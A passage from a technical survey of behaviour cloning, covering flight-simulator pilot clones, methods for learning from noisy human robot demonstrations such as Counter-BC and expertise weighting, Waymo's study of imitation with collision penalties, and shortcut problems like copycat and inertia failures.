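| Altitude (feet) | 21 | 34 | 14 |
| Climb rate (feet per minute) | 194 | 94 | 104 |
| Bank angle (degrees) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

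The CART clone was steadier than the pilot on all three measures, and the C4.5 clone was steadier on two. The evidence comes from one pilot and one manoeuvre, and the clones had been given the goal. Like averaging, pruning can remove a pilot's random wobble but not a consistent habit.

### Why the clones broke

Bain and Sammut complain that the early clones could fail when the starting conditions changed or something disturbed the aircraft, and that their rules were often too long for anyone to understand. The rules for the landing stage were 8,542 lines of code long. Šuc and Bratko add that the training procedure was unreliable, since typically well under half of the clones it produced could do the task at all.

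Even a successful clone could give a false picture of the skill. One of Bratko's students later applied a learning program to recordings of his own pole balancing. The clone balanced the pole, but it reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as he did. It behaved more like the textbook formula than like him.

A simplified version of one clone's left-turn rules shows why changes caused trouble. The clone banks left until the compass reading reaches 114, then rolls gently back to the right. A separate tree pulls the nose up whenever the wings are tilted, so together the two trees produce a coordinated turn, although neither refers to the other. But 114 is only right for this route. If the turn had to end on a different heading, the clone would still roll back at 114, where a pilot would adjust.

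A pilot's action depends on the goal as well as the state of the aircraft, and as Bratko points out, the goal exists only in the operator's head. The recordings therefore lack information that determined the action, like those of the junction with the unseen traffic light. Dividing the flight into stages supplied part of this information, but within a stage the clone had no representation of the goal. Bain and Sammut note that training with added disturbances made clones somewhat more robust. This training still could not teach them how to reach a goal from a situation unlike any in the recordings.

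### Learning goals and effects separately

An engineer can also write the goals down. Bain and Sammut describe CHURPS, a system in which an expert estimates how strongly each control affects each quantity, such as airspeed or pitch. A program then selects a control for each goal. For the left turn, the expert had to specify a roll of 25 degrees, give or take 2, and ranges for pitch, airspeed and climb speed. The controllers flew more smoothly and robustly than clones but needed far more help from the expert.

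Bain and Sammut's method, GRAIL, learns two sets of rules from the recordings. One set, the goal rules, gives the pilot's target in a given situation. In one example for take-off, the target pitch is 0 degrees until the aircraft has travelled a certain distance. It then rises in steps to 10 degrees, drops to 4 degrees at 1,919 feet, and drops to 2 degrees at 1,999 feet as the aircraft levels out.

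Effects rules describe what the controls do. An elevator setting of −0.28 raises the nose at a rate of 3, −0.19 raises it at a rate of 1, 0 holds it still, and 0.9 lowers it at a rate of 1. To choose an action, the controller subtracts the current pitch from the target and picks the rule with the closest rate. If the nose is at 39 and the target is 40, the difference is 1, so the controller sets the elevator to −0.19. If the nose is at 20 and the target is 100, the difference is 80 and the closest rate is 3, so it sets the elevator to −0.28. The same four rules apply when the target changes.

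GRAIL's rules were much shorter, at 65 lines of code instead of 221 for take-off and 680 instead of 8,542 for landing. For take-off, the method needed one recorded flight instead of 30. The number of examples fell less, from 1,804 to 1,014, because GRAIL sampled the flight at regular intervals and so got more examples from each recording. The GRAIL clone approached the runway reasonably well but had not managed to land, which the older clones could do. Bain and Sammut expected it to cope better with changed starting conditions but had not yet shown this.

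### Following a path with a model of the machine

Bratko and Šuc took the separation further. Their controllers learn the path that the operator is trying to follow, expressed as relations between quantities rather than as a fixed sequence of positions. They also learn a model that predicts how the machine responds to its controls. At each moment, the controller searches for the action with the predicted result closest to the path:

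$$\text{action} = \arg\min_{a}\ \text{difference}\big(\text{model}(\text{state}, a),\ \text{desired state}\big).$$

Later driving planners make a similar division between choosing where to go and working out how to get there.

Šuc and Bratko first tried this on a simulated container crane, where the hard part is stopping the load from swinging. From a recording of the fastest operator, they extracted a rule that the trolley should speed up as the rope angle increases and slow down as it decreases, which damps the swing. A second rule has the trolley speed up over the first part of the journey and slow down over the rest. These rules give only the direction of each relationship, so many formulas satisfy them.

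To test robustness, the researchers generated 30 such controllers at random, with only basic knowledge of the task built in, and ran each from six altered starting positions. The controllers succeeded in 162 of 180 runs, the same proportion as from the original start. When the researchers used more knowledge of the task to narrow the choice, the best controller took 38 seconds, compared with 51 for the fastest human run. That gain came partly from the researchers' knowledge and from trying many variants, so the clean-up effect doesn't explain all of it.

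*Learning to Fly Simple and Robust* (Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, 2004) applied the method to a simulated training aircraft. Three pilots flew a circuit through eight square "windows" in the sky, each 200 feet across, and landed. The method derived two simple rules from the recordings. The further the next window lies to the left or right, the more the aircraft should bank that way, and the further it lies above or below, the more the nose should point up or down.

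One controller that follows these rules sets the desired roll to −1.8 times the angle to the window, where positive angles are to the left and negative roll is a left bank. For a window 5 degrees to the left, the desired roll is −9 degrees. With the wings level and an airspeed of 100, the learned linear model predicts that the roll one second later will be 2.773 times the sideways stick position, minus 0.145. A stick position of about −3.2 therefore gives the desired roll. On a flight not used for training, the model's roll predictions were off by 0.43 degrees on average.

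Such a controller doesn't need a recorded example of each recovery. If a gust pushes the aircraft to the right, the window is further to the left, so the desired bank changes. The model also describes how the machine responds to its controls, which the recordings of cars A and B did not show. A flight with climbs and turns is varied enough to estimate the aircraft's response.

Of 50 controllers generated at random to fit the learned rules, 27 flew the circuit at least partially. A partial success meant passing through five or more windows, missing the others by less than 100 feet, and landing. The researchers then took ten controllers that had completed the circuit perfectly and gave them harder tests:

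- With turbulence, which none of the training flights had included, all ten succeeded at least partially.
- On a changed route with a sharper left turn and a climbing right turn, a manoeuvre absent from the recordings, eight of the ten did.

Results were similar with both changes at once. These are good results for controllers trained only on calm flights along a single route. But the ten controllers were selected for their success on the original task, and the researchers did not test direct clones the same way, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

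### Help from people, and no guarantees

People supplied much of the structure in these controllers. Šuc and colleagues acknowledge that an expert had to choose the quantities that describe the path. Their airspeed rule was also tied to one flight plan because it depended on distance from the runway. Isaac and Sammut's system in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* learned both the goal settings and the control skill from recordings, and reused the learned manoeuvres on a route that included new ones.

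Bain and Sammut also describe Parvaz, a 1997 system that let people correct the autopilot while it was flying. When the aircraft left the desired path, a trainer could either write a new rule or take over and demonstrate. Trainers could write rules for most of the flight, but some found the difficult parts easier to demonstrate, and landing was especially hard to put into words. The system used each demonstration to add exceptions to the existing rules. Parvaz came more than a decade before DAgger and has much in common with later methods that learn from human takeovers.

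None of this work guaranteed safe behaviour, and all the flying took place in simulators. Camacho and Brazdil counted a flight as successful if the aircraft did not crash. Their C4.5 clone succeeded on all 90 flights, but a third version, built from logical rules and linear formulas, did not. Its prediction errors on held-back data were about the same as the CART clone's or slightly lower, so an open-loop test would not have revealed the problem. The researchers blamed the formulas, which could produce very large control movements in unfamiliar situations and make the aircraft unstable. They were considering a fixed limit on the size of the control values.

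## Robots taught by ordinary people: separating intention from error

In the 1990s, researchers who trained decision trees to imitate pilots removed the pilots' slips by pruning the trees, and ran the flight simulator after each cut to check that the clone could still fly. This is harder with a robot in a workshop or a care home. Its teachers are seldom experts, testing half-trained versions near them is risky, and the learner is usually a neural network, which has no branches to prune. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer what the teachers intended from the recordings alone.

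An advantage of this approach is that a program can clean up a dataset before the robot moves, whereas with DAgger the policy must make its mistakes before anyone can label them. Sagheb and Losey (2025) add in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* that re-recording is often impossible, for instance when the data come from remote users, and that having people grade thousands of demonstrations is slow and subjective. If the teachers share an aim but make different errors, their combined recordings also reveal more about that aim than any single demonstration.

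### Actions a person might have meant

Sagheb and Losey treat each recorded action as the intended action plus an unknown error. Their method, Counter-BC, trains the policy on a set of nearby actions that the person might have meant, as well as on the recorded one. They start from a general loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)} \; \sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} -R(s,a')\,\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s).$$

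The outer sum runs over the recorded pairs of situation $s$ and action $a$. $C(s,a)$ is the set of candidate actions for that pair, and $R(s,a')$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for each candidate $a'$. Ordinary cloning is the special case where the recorded action is the only candidate and has a weight of 1. In Counter-BC, the candidates are all actions within a radius $\Delta$ of the recorded one. Each candidate's weight is its probability under the current policy, divided by the total probability of all the candidates.

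Suppose a driver meant to steer at 5 degrees but the recorded angle is 6. With a radius of 1 degree and whole-number angles, the candidates are 5, 6 and 7. If the half-trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, so training on this recording moves the policy mainly towards 5. The policy may already favour 5 because of other recordings. If the recorded angle in a nearly identical situation is 4 degrees, the candidates are 3, 4 and 5, and 5 is the only angle on both lists. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs in similar situations, so training favours an angle that fits both recordings.

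The loss for each recording has two parts. The first is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread across the candidates, and the second is the negative logarithm of the total probability the policy gives to the candidates. In the example, the two parts are 0.94 and 0.11. Neither part favours the recorded angle of 6, so a confident choice of 5 or 7 would score just as well.

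The algorithm has five steps:

1. The engineer scales the actions to a standard size and chooses a radius. Sagheb and Losey recommend 0.2 for skilled teachers and up to 0.5 for beginners, and mostly used 0.4.
2. The program draws a sample of candidates around every recorded action, once, before training starts.
3. For each recording, it computes the current policy's probability for every candidate and turns these into weights.
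4. It adds up the loss and adjusts the network to reduce it.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of passes through the data.

Training takes about five times as long as ordinary cloning. The method reduces to ordinary cloning when the radius is zero. With an unlimited radius, any policy that assigns near-certainty to its actions fits perfectly, even if it always takes the same action. Sagheb and Losey found that performance rose with the radius up to a point and then fell, sometimes below that of ordinary cloning. They have no automatic way to choose the radius.

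They also acknowledge that the method suits tasks with one right way to do them. They expect the policy to settle on one side if drivers pass an obstacle on both, but the loss does not guarantee this. In the earlier lane example, the drivers passed 1 m to the left or right of the obstacle's centre. With a radius of 1.2 m, only positions within 0.2 m of the centre fit every recording, so the policy with the lowest loss drives into the obstacle.

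### Trusting the common action or the skilled teacher

Sagheb and Losey show that several earlier methods use the same general loss, with the recorded action as the only candidate for the intended action. These methods can give a recording more or less weight, but they cannot treat a different action as the intended one.

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, train a first policy by ordinary cloning, then train a new one in each later round. In these later rounds, they weight each recorded action by the probability the previous policy assigned to it, so likelier actions count for more.

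At the bend in the first section, an inattentive driver went straight on in two of ten approaches, so ordinary cloning learns odds of 4 to 1 in favour of left. In an idealised version of the method, each later round multiplies the odds by 4, so they reach 16 to 1 in the second round and 1,024 to 1 in the fifth. The clone then goes straight on about once in 1,000 approaches instead of once in five. If the driver had been inattentive in six of the ten approaches, five rounds would have raised the share of wrong actions from 60% to 88%.

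Sasaki and Yamashina used five rounds and averaged five policies in each, which takes 25 times the computation of ordinary cloning. They tested the method on four simulated walking and running bodies, using demonstrations from a trained program that sometimes took a bad action. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the program without errors. In one set of tests, the mean score was 0.20 for a single clone, 0.44 for an average of five ordinary clones, and 0.75 for the full method. Averaging several policies accounts for much of the gain. Results were worse when the bad action was always the same one, because repeated errors can form their own peak in the distribution of demonstrated actions.

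Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use one more piece of information, namely who recorded what. Their method, ILEED, gives each demonstrator an expertise $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which can vary with the situation. Where there are $|A|$ possible actions, it assumes that the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability

$$\rho\,\pi^{*}(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|},$$

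where $\pi^{*}$ is the ideal policy. With four possible actions, one of them right, a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.6 takes the right one 70% of the time. For continuous actions, lower expertise means a wider spread around the ideal action. The program doesn't know the policy or the expertise levels at first, and adjusts both together until they make the recordings as probable as possible. In effect, demonstrators who agree with the emerging policy gain influence over it.

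Beliaev and colleagues tested this on data from robomimic, a 2021 study of robot arms learning from people of differing skill. In one task, an arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Six people recorded 50 demonstrations each, and the robomimic researchers sorted them into a better, a middling and a worse pair. A clone with memory succeeded 66.0% of the time when trained on the better pair's recordings, 45.3% on the middling pair's and 39.3% on the worse pair's. But it succeeded 78.0% of the time with all six people's recordings and 74.0% without the worse pair's, so poor demonstrations can still be useful when good ones are scarce.

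Expertise weighting improved the results for each pair by about seven or eight percentage points. With all six people's recordings, it and the ordinary clone both scored 78.0%. These are averages over three training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The benefit was much larger in some simulated tests where most demonstrators acted almost at random.

### Twenty people and an air hockey table

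Sagheb and Losey compared Counter-BC with these methods in four simulated tasks. In the first, a car crosses a junction while another car reacts to it. The second is to balance a pole on a cart, and the third is to drive round a racetrack using only camera images. The fourth uses robomimic's recordings of robot arms. For the first three tasks, 20 people provided demonstrations, and the researchers also tested programs that imitated imperfect teachers. The paper gives these improvements in performance:

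| Counter-BC compared with | Junction | Pole balancing | Racetrack | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 10% | 39% | 2,370% | 21% |
| Cloning with memory | 8% | 51% | 276% | 15% |
| Sasaki and Yamashina's method | 9% | 38% | 563% | 11% |
| Expertise weighting | 144% | 129% | 1,179% | 13% |

The racetrack percentages are hard to interpret, because gains that large usually mean the baseline scored close to zero. The other comparisons with ordinary cloning show a moderate benefit. When the researchers varied the amount of artificial noise, all the methods performed about equally well on clean data, and Counter-BC's advantage grew as the noise increased.

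The artificial teachers earned average rewards similar to those of the human teachers, but Sagheb and Losey do not claim that the two groups' errors had the same structure. Sasaki and Yamashina's method occasionally performed best when the artificial teacher made purely random errors, because the right action was then still the most common one, but Counter-BC did better with human teachers. This hints that the errors differed in structure, so a method that copes well with injected noise may cope less well with people.

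The same 20 people then taught a real robot arm to play air hockey. Each practised with a joystick for two to five minutes and then recorded two minutes of play, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off-centre. The researchers pooled the recordings and drew random samples of five sizes, from 200 to 3,200 situations (10 seconds to 2 minutes 40 seconds of play). They trained each method from scratch ten times at each size, and each time counted how many times the robot hit the puck before missing it.

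On average over these 50 trials, Counter-BC hit the puck more often than any of the three other methods and took less time per hit. Both differences were statistically significant. The arm also travelled a shorter distance per hit than with ordinary cloning or Sasaki and Yamashina's method. Expertise weighting matched it on distance, but only because its robot barely moved and often missed.

This is good evidence that the method helps with real human errors when data are scarce, though two features of the comparison favour Counter-BC. Expertise weighting is designed to use information about who recorded which data, but it had none here. The largest sample also contained only about 7% of the roughly 48,000 recorded situations. Random errors matter most in small samples, so ordinary cloning might have matched Counter-BC if it had trained on all the recorded situations.

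### Repairing damaged recordings

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, correct the dataset before training a policy. They first look for outliers, examining states and actions separately. They train a program to compress each item into a few numbers, then measure how isolated the compressed item is from its neighbours. They treat the least isolated half as clean.

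The researchers then train two diffusion models on the pairs where both the state and the action look clean. One model learns to remove noise from an action given the state, and the other learns to remove noise from a state given the action. Another network estimates how badly each suspect state or action is damaged, so that the models change it only as much as necessary. The program discards pairs in which both the state and the action look suspect.

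On a simulated task where a robot arm lifts an object to a target, with 20% of states and 20% of actions corrupted, this raised the success rate of ordinary cloning from 44.4% to 90.5%. Sasaki and Yamashina's method reached 52.9%. It also raised ordinary cloning's success rate from 68.0% to 79.6% for pushing an object and, with 40% corruption, from 45.6% to 51.7% for rotating a block in a simulated hand.

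Repairing the recordings helped even more with a diffusion policy, which can represent two routes round an obstacle. Its success rate on the lifting task rose from 25.8% with the damaged recordings to 97.4% with the repaired ones. Before the repair, it had done worse than ordinary cloning, perhaps because a policy flexible enough to represent several good routes can also represent the errors.

These demonstrators were trained programs, and the researchers added the noise to the recordings afterwards. Such noise resembles the errors of a faulty sensor more than those of a clumsy teacher. When a person overshoots, the arm really moves, and the overshoot affects everything recorded afterwards. Chen and colleagues say that their method does not try to correct poor demonstrations that were recorded accurately.

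The method relies on most of the data being right. When the researchers treated 50% of the data as clean, the lifting task succeeded 90.5% of the time. At 90%, success fell to 53.8% because too much noise got through, and at 40% it fell to 32.6% because too little data remained. The method coped with some systematic errors. When every corrupted value was too high by the same amount on average, ordinary cloning succeeded 8.8% of the time and the repaired version 76.4%. But only a fifth of the values were corrupted, so the method still had mostly correct values to learn from.

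### When most teachers share a habit

Consider people who teach a robot arm to carry a tool past a seated colleague. The rule is to keep the tool 30 cm away. In one group, everyone tries to follow the rule but steers imprecisely, and typical passes are at 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38 cm. In another group, eight of ten people know the rule but habitually cut the corner at 15 cm, and the other two keep to 30 cm. Simplified versions of the five methods would give roughly these results:

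| Method | Scattered errors | Shared habit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 30 cm | 18 cm |
| Favouring the common action | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| Expertise weighting | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| Counter-BC, radius 10 cm | 28–32 cm | 20–25 cm |
| Diffusion restoration | 30 cm | 15 cm |

All five methods recover the intended distance from the first group. Ordinary cloning can too, given enough recordings, so the five methods help mainly by needing less data or tolerating larger errors. None of them recovers the intended distance from the second group, and three do worse than ordinary cloning. Expertise weighting would rate the two careful people as the least skilled because they disagree with everyone else. Restoration would probably flag their passes as damaged and change them to 15 cm.

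Counter-BC comes closer to the rule because distances of 20 to 25 cm are within 10 cm of every recording. This depends on the two careful people, because if all ten cut the corner, every distance from 5 to 25 cm would fit equally well, and the loss does not favour corrections away from the colleague over corrections towards them. With a radius of 15 cm, the correct distance of 30 cm would be within range of every recording in the mixed group, but it would fit no better than any other distance from 15 to 30 cm.

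What matters is how far the errors agree with one another, more than how many people make them. Let $\eta$ be the share of actions that are errors, and $\rho$ now the largest share of those errors that take the same form. The intended action is certain to be the most common one if

$$1-\eta > \eta\rho.$$

If the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong actions, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the condition holds until about 91% of actions are errors. If every error is the same wrong action, $\rho$ is 1 and the limit is 50%. Sriraman and colleagues prove a guarantee containing the same expression for a learner who can question a demonstrator with unknown noise. In that guarantee, the number of rounds of questions grows in proportion to $1/(1-\eta(1+\rho))^2$, which becomes infinite at the point where the condition starts to fail.

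In one of Beliaev and colleagues' simulations, weighting demonstrators by expertise let a learner tolerate a lot of scattered error. The learner had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles, and nine of the ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. Ordinary cloning earned an average reward of 0.18 out of a possible 1, while expertise weighting earned 0.91. The nine bad demonstrators did little harm to the weighted learner because their errors had no common pattern.

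Ordinary people teaching a robot are likely to make both errors that vary from person to person and errors they share. Their hands slip in different directions, but they may all rush or find the same joystick movement awkward. To correct the shared errors, someone has to add information that the recordings don't contain, either by stating the rule or by marking some demonstrations as bad, as in one of the later obstacle-course experiments.

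None of the four papers behind these methods reports a separate count of safety violations. Sagheb and Losey's junction task involves avoiding another car, but they report only the total reward. In air hockey, they measured hits, distance and time. Sasaki and Yamashina report rewards, and Chen and colleagues report success rates and, for a walking task, a reward. Beliaev and colleagues' grid comes closest to a safety test because a collision ends the run and incurs a large penalty. Their average of 0.91 means there can have been few collisions, but they do not report how many.

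## Waymo's 100,000 miles of city driving: copying with and without a collision penalty

The researchers who learned from ordinary people's demonstrations measured rewards and task success, but did not count safety failures separately. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, counted how often driving policies collided or left the road in simulation. The team trained these policies on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, with and without a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road.

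### The recordings and the difficulty ranking

A fleet of vehicles in San Francisco made the recordings. The researchers cut them into ten-second segments, 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing, and kept all of a vehicle's segments from the same day in the same set. If the training segments don't overlap, they total about 17,800 hours. The car's sensors measured its position and its surroundings 15 times a second. The policies use these measurements, a map, the traffic lights and a planned route rather than raw camera images.

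Lu and colleagues describe the data as human driving, but some of the demonstrators may have been programs. They took the data from Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, who write in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) that the expert in such a fleet can be a mix of human drivers and well-tested driving programs.

Most of the driving was uneventful. Bronstein and colleagues examined a random sample of segments and found that the recording car was the only road user moving in about half of them. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect its driving. A policy trained on a tenth of the data did as well as one trained on all of it, so adding more recordings of the same kind no longer helped.

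Waymo's engineers routinely replay recorded scenes in simulation with an experimental driving program in control of the car. A network learned to predict the outcome from the recording alone, using 5,600 scenes that had led to a collision or near miss and 80,000 that had not. It could then score millions of other scenes without simulating them. Lu and colleagues used the scores to select the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate pool of 4 million segments. The scores reflect how hard a scene is for Waymo's programs, which Lu and colleagues treat as a stand-in for how rare it is.

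### Closed-loop imitation

Lu and colleagues compared four methods, including plain cloning and reinforcement learning without demonstrations. A third, model-based generative adversarial imitation learning (MGAIL), copies the demonstrator but lets the policy drive during training. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues explain how MGAIL works in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022).

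The policy drives a simulated car from the start of a recorded segment. A second network, the discriminator, looks at single situations and estimates the probability $D(s)$ that situation $s$ came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. Training improves the discriminator's guesses and, at the same time, adjusts the policy to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log D(s)\right],$$

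where the average runs over the situations that the policy itself reaches. If the car drifts towards a kerb and the discriminator gives the situation a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If the discriminator cannot tell the two drivers apart, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The simulator's equations are differentiable, so the training program can trace a bad situation back to the earlier steering that caused it and correct that. Plain cloning treats every moment separately.

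Like DAgger, this method trains the policy in the situations that its own mistakes create, but nobody has to label those situations. In theory, its worst-case error grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than the square of the length. Bronstein and colleagues got their best results by adding the ordinary cloning loss to the discriminator's loss.

But the discriminator only rewards resemblance to the demonstrator. A car that clips a wing mirror during an otherwise normal manoeuvre looks almost exactly like one that misses it by a hand's width. Lu and colleagues suggest this is why closed-loop imitation tolerates small collisions.

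### Adding a penalty

Their own method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning with a reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

The first term is the expected total reward when the policy drives in simulation, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The second term is the cloning objective over the $M$ recorded pairs, and $\lambda$ is the weight on imitation. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.92, so a reward counts for 8% less with each step of delay. If the simulator runs at 15 steps a second, like the recordings, a penalty one second away counts for 29% of an immediate one.

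Nobody had to write a reward for good driving, because the demonstrations supply most of that. The reward consists of two penalties. Let $d$ be the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $b$ the distance from the car to the road edge, negative once the car is off the road. Then

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d-1,\;0), \qquad R_{\text{off-road}} = \max\big(-2,\; \min(b-1,\;0)\big),$$

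and $r_t$ is their sum at step $t$. A car that squeezes past a van with 0.6 m to spare, 0.7 m inside the road edge, scores −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7 at that step. With more than a metre of room on both sides, it scores zero.

These are soft constraints. One step in contact with another vehicle adds a penalty of 1, the same as two steps half a metre away, and a large enough weight on imitation can outweigh either. Increasing the penalty gradually helps training because it gives the policy a training signal before a crash. When the researchers instead used a flat penalty of 1 for each collision or road departure, failures rose.

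### The results

A ten-second segment counts as a failure if the car touches another road user or object, or leaves the drivable surface. The table gives the percentage of segments that failed, averaged over three training runs. The last column compares how far the policy travelled along the route with how far the demonstrator did, over all scenes.

| Method | Trained on | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance |
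|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | All scenes | 9.74 | 6.72 | 4.35 | 99% |
| Closed-loop imitation | All scenes | 7.28 | 4.22 | 2.48 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | All scenes | 5.29 | 4.64 | 6.66 | 78% |
| Imitation plus penalty | All scenes | 3.72 | 2.88 | 3.35 | 95% |
| Cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | Hardest 10% | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97% |
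| Reinforcement learning alone | Hardest 10% | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation plus penalty | Hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88% |

The choice of data made the largest difference to cloning. Training on the hardest tenth cut its failure rate in the hardest scenes from 9.74% to 5.79%, with a sixteenth as many segments. Training on only the hardest 1% raised that rate to 7.66%, and cloning failed in 6.85% of all scenes, probably because it had too few examples of any kind of scene.

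When the policy was trained on only the hardest tenth of the data, letting it drive during training lowered its failure rate in the hardest scenes from 5.79% to 4.21%, and adding the penalty lowered it by about as much again, to 2.59%. Over all scenes, letting it drive lowered the failure rate from 3.64% to 2.45%, but the rate with the penalty was slightly higher, at 2.81%. That difference could be chance, given how much the training runs varied.

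In ordinary traffic, then, cloning mainly lacks feedback from its own driving, which closed-loop imitation provides without an explicit collision penalty. Imitation is not enough in hard scenes, but penalties alone are not enough either. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations did about as well as closed-loop imitation in the hardest scenes, but it swerved, accelerated abruptly, covered 71% of the demonstrator's distance and failed more than twice as often across all scenes.

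The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. For example, the cloned policy chose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration, while the policy with the penalty chose from a continuous range. The results therefore compare whole methods, and some of each gap may come from details like this.

The penalty also made the car slower, so closed-loop imitation's lead over all scenes widens when failures are divided by distance covered, to about 2.5 against 3.2 for the policy trained with the penalty. Neither penalty rewards the car for moving, and stopping helps it stay a metre from everything. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the policy much less safe, while a large one made the policy worse.

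Oddly, the method with the penalty had a higher failure rate across all scenes than in the hardest tenth. Slow driving might explain this, because the other vehicles in the simulation cannot brake and can hit a slow car from behind on an open road. Reinforcement learning alone, the slowest method, shows the same pattern more strongly. The shortage of easy scenes in the training data for the method with the penalty doesn't explain its result, because the same thing happened when it trained on all scenes.

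All of these failure rates are far too high for a public road. An hour of driving contains 360 ten-second segments, so a failure rate of 2.81% means about ten failures an hour, and 2.45% means about nine.

### Traffic that cannot react

Some of those failures would not happen on a real street, because other road users in the simulation replay their recorded movements whatever the policy does. The researchers kept segments to ten seconds partly to limit how far the policy could stray from the recording, but a car that strays can still end up in the path of a vehicle whose driver would have braked in reality.

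Lu and colleagues sorted a small sample of failures from the harder scenes by cause. The counts add up to 40 for each method:

| Cause | Closed-loop imitation | Imitation plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something in passing | 16 | 8 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 2 | 1 |
| Entered another lane badly and collided | 0 | 7 |
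| Hit by a replayed road user | 6 | 15 |

If the same proportions hold in the hardest 1% of scenes, excluding collisions where replayed traffic hit the car lowers the failure rate from 4.21% to about 3.6% for closed-loop imitation, and from 2.59% to about 1.6% with the penalty. The simulator may therefore understate the benefit of the penalty. But the sample is small, and unpredictable driving by the car may have contributed to some of these collisions.

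The penalty reduced clipping and leaving the road, which it measured directly. It has no term for lane markings, and the method that used it made all seven bad lane changes. It has no term for traffic lights either, so the policy learned to stop at red lights only by imitation. The test counted a red-light violation only if it led to a collision.

Bronstein and colleagues tested closed-loop imitation with simulated road users that react. They warn that any imitation model used for planning still needs extra measures to enforce hard constraints such as avoiding collisions. Waymo's robotaxis use a separate on-board validation layer for this. They also point out that replayed traffic can reveal the demonstrator's route. For example, if the cars at a junction wait for the demonstrator to turn left, a policy can learn to turn left because they are waiting.

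### Copying the present speed

Relying on such a clue is shortcut learning, and the most common shortcut in driving is the car's own recent behaviour. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a clone can predict their actions well without using information about the road. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

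Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds every two and a half minutes. At twenty decisions a second, the driver brakes in 60 of every 3,000 steps, or 2%, the same share as in Kieto's recordings. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only twice in those 3,000 steps, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it scores 99.93% in an open-loop test. In closed loop, the policy repeats its own last action instead, and because it has never braked, it never starts braking.

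Real clones are rarely this extreme, because they also use the camera to some extent. They usually keep to their current speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

This complicates the advice to give a policy a short memory. Memory supplies missing information, but it also shows what the driver was just doing, and a network that minimises its prediction error will use whichever clue best predicts the driver's recorded actions.

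### How extra information can make a clone worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. Masking the dashboard forces the clone to rely on whether there is a pedestrian in the road, so it drives better despite having less information.

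To test this, they trained two clones on the same synthetic demonstrations for each of five simple control tasks and video games, including Pong. Only one clone could see the demonstrator's previous action, for example as a small symbol in the corner of the screen. Both clones predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but the one that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it scored lower despite having a lower prediction error.

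They found the same pattern in other researchers' results from a realistic driving game. A clone given the car's recent path was better at predicting human driving left out of its training data than a clone without it. But when driving in the game, it covered 46% less distance and collided about twice as often, although the number of collisions varied widely.

To address this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works. They do this either by running the policy with different subsets and comparing the total rewards, or by asking the demonstrator about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions. In two of the control tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to identify the inputs that mattered. An earlier form of closed-loop imitation also solved one of these tasks, but it needed about 1,500 runs and did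 no better than chance on the video games. De Haan and colleagues had not yet tried their method on realistic driving.

### More data, more waiting

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in the CARLA driving simulator, which they call the inertia problem. Their demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. A car that has stopped at a red light stays still in almost every recorded frame, so the clone learns that a stopped car should stay stopped, and it doesn't set off again after stopping at a light.

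Codevilla and colleagues trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of test drives that ended with the car sitting still rose with the amount of data. In most test conditions, 10 hours gave the best results. The extra hours were mostly ordinary driving, which strengthened the misleading pattern faster than it added variety.

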